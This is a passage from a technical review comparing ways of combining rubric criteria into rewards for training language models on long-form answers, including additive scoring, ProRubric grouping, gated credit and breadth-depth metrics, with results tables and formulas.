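The science test questions come from ResearchQA, where the aim is broad coverage of the literature. With the smaller model, the policy trained with ProRubric gets a coverage score of 61.1, compared with 62.9 for the one trained with additive scoring. With the larger model, the scores are 64.9 and 65.8. According to the researchers, the ProRubric policy tends to summarize the main methods in a field and sometimes leaves out unusual ones that the additive policy lists. The size of the gap is uncertain, since it was 0, 1.3 and 4.1 points in the smaller model's three runs.

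On the general criteria, the ProRubric answers to these questions scored 3.7 points below the untrained model's, and the additive answers scored 11.2 points below. A reader who wants a list of every published method might still choose the additive policy, but the council choosing a bus probably wouldn't. A developer could use additive scoring for questions that ask for a complete list and grouping for questions that ask for a decision, although no one seems to have tested this combination.

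### Missing faults or the weighted sum

The right fix depends on why answers get worse. If rubrics leave out important faults, as Mahmoud and colleagues think, the developer needs new criteria. If the weighted sum causes most of the harm, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues, the developer needs a new way to combine the existing criteria.

The evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues is correlational, and the pattern they found would also fit a harmful weighted sum.

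The grouping experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the reward but not the wording of the criteria. It shows that the way criteria are combined matters in medicine. However, the grouped policy remained 19 points below the untrained model, so most of the loss either has another cause or would take a different way of combining criteria to fix.

Another run in the same paper supports the missing-fault explanation. In that run, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address what the person asked, stay within scope and suit that person.

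| | Without the added criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Whole checklist judged at once | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding this criterion to the additive reward helped about as much as grouping the original criteria. The two repairs also worked together, which suggests they address at least partly different problems. Coverage didn't fall in either the additive or the ProRubric runs.

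The added criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physician criteria, so the policy's gain on them is less surprising than a gain on an unrelated test would be. It was also heavily weighted, carrying a fifth of the total weight in a rubric that ProRubric would divide into four groups. Tripling the weight of critical criteria had not helped, so the gain probably also depended on what the new criterion measured.

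The judge applied the criterion unreliably. It marked the criterion as unmet for 54% of the untrained model's answers, and a second model rated about half of a sample of those verdicts as unwarranted. Adding terms from the rubric raised the failure rate to 82%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57%. So the criterion mostly discouraged extra material and was poor at detecting a missing recommendation.

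Experiments that compare ways of combining criteria also change the judge's task. An additive judge scores each criterion separately, while a judge scoring groups decides whether all the criteria in a group are met. A judge giving one overall score can also penalize faults that the checklist omits, as the penalty for the needless test suggests. Part of the improvement from judging the whole checklist at once may therefore come from penalizing those faults.

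A cleaner experiment would collect a verdict on every criterion, then train one policy on the sum of the verdicts and another on their product within each group. Any difference between the policies would come only from how the verdicts were combined. Judging each criterion separately would also avoid a likely weakness in group verdicts, since the most common judging error Mahmoud and colleagues found was accepting a two-part criterion when only one part was met.

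When the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, its errors accumulate. If a report meets all eight criteria in a group and the judge wrongly rejects each with a probability of 5%, the report loses credit for the group 34% of the time. Smaller groups would reduce this problem.

Another result suggests that the criteria can be useful even when optimizing their sum does harm. The researchers trained a model to imitate published answers, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. It scored 66.3 on the physician criteria, above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric's coverage on HealthBench. But it lost accuracy on other tests, and the larger model dropped 12 points on a graduate-level science test.

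### Gated credit during training

Some rewards give no credit for one property until the answer has another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, divide each rubric into required and optional points. Required points earn up to 0.8 in total, and optional points earn up to 0.2 more, but only if the answer covers every required point. An answer with four of five required points and all ten optional ones scores 0.64, while one with all five required points and no optional ones scores 0.8. In the bus report, mentioning noise would earn nothing until the report included the cost comparison.

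The researchers combined this coverage score with grounding, which they define as having no unsupported or contradicted sentences. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on long-form questions using several versions of the reward. The last column shows the score on CL-bench, a separate benchmark scored with checklists.

| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench |
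|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4% | 45.9 | 16.0 | 12.6 |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 33.4 | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6 | 36.0 | 15.9 |
| Half grounding, half coverage | 25.8% | 48.0 | 23.0 | 13.5 |
| 50% grounding, 40% coverage, 10% relevance | 27.3% | 49.9 | 24.9 | 13.6 |

Training on coverage alone more than doubled the number of factual sentences and halved the share of fully grounded answers. Training on grounding alone led to answers with less content. The mixed rewards improved all three quality measures. They didn't require full grounding, so an answer with one unsupported sentence could still earn credit for coverage.

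Wang and colleagues report that rewards which multiply coverage by grounding did poorly on tasks unlike the training questions, as did rewards for grounding alone, but they give no figures. They also say the coverage score in their main results counts only for grounded answers. The published scores can't follow that rule, because the coverage-only policy scored 54.6 while fewer than 10% of its answers were fully grounded.

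An all-or-nothing gate would be harder still to satisfy in a research report. If each factual sentence has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, a report with 100 of them has a 37% chance of being fully grounded, and one with 300 has a 5% chance. The gate would also reward the policy for making fewer claims. A narrower gate could give credit for a criterion only when a source supports the passage that meets it, so an error about battery recycling wouldn't cancel the credit for the cost comparison.

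A gate can also follow the steps of an argument. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) marks some criteria as prerequisites for others and reduces the credit for later steps when an earlier one fails. A recommendation to charge buses at the depot could then earn full credit only if the report had established that the grid connection can supply enough power. Someone has to label these prerequisites for each rubric. ProRubric avoids this labeling by using groups.

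### Separate scores for breadth and depth

Benchmarks have used other methods to keep breadth from hiding a lack of depth. The two below evaluate finished reports, and neither paper trains a policy on its score.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, build a tree of linked facts from Wikipedia for each research question. Ten main branches represent directions the report could explore, and each branch has up to 31 relations between topics. A judge decides whether the report covers each relation. Breadth gives every branch equal weight, while depth gives more weight to the branches that the report follows furthest. The overall score is the geometric mean

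$$S=\sqrt{B\,D}$$

where $B$ is breadth and $D$ is depth. A report with breadth 0.9 and depth 0.2 scores 0.42, below the 0.5 of a report that has 0.5 on both. An ordinary average would put the first report ahead, at 0.55. Raising its depth by 0.1 would add about 0.10 to the geometric mean, and raising its breadth by the same amount would add only 0.02.

Depth here means following a chain of related facts, which is not the same as good analysis. The formulas work upward from the ends of each branch. If $x$ is 1 when the report covers a relation and 0 when it doesn't, and $b$ and $d$ summarize the breadth and depth of the relations below it, then

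$$B=0.6x+0.4b,\qquad D=0.25x+0.75d\,(0.75+0.25x)$$

A gap in the chain therefore reduces the credit for later facts but doesn't remove it.

Three experts rated 72 reports. Among reports on the same question, the overall score had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.60 for a simple count of covered relations. Reports also don't need to be long to score well. Grok 4.5 averaged 1,732 words and scored 51.0, while Perplexity's deep research agent averaged 8,987 words and scored 46.1.

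As a training reward, though, the formula could still favor brief mentions. A report that covers only the first relation in each of the ten branches has breadth 0.6 and depth 0.25, and scores 0.39. A report that fully covers two branches and ignores the rest has breadth 0.2 and depth 0.75, and gets the same score. The first needs ten relations and the second up to 62, so the ten mentions are a much easier way for the policy to earn that score. Changing the breadth weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.25 and 0.75 would lower the first report's score to 0.25 without affecting the second.

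*DEER* comes closer to separating a mention from an analysis. Its coverage items measure whether the report contains the required parts and fully addresses them, wherever they occur, and its quality items rate how well the report carries them out. A developer could combine the two scores with a geometric mean, so that a report couldn't make up for weak analysis by covering more subtopics. The quality score depends on the judge recognizing weak analysis, so before training on the combined score, the developer should replace several explanations in finished reports with one-sentence mentions and check that the score falls clearly.
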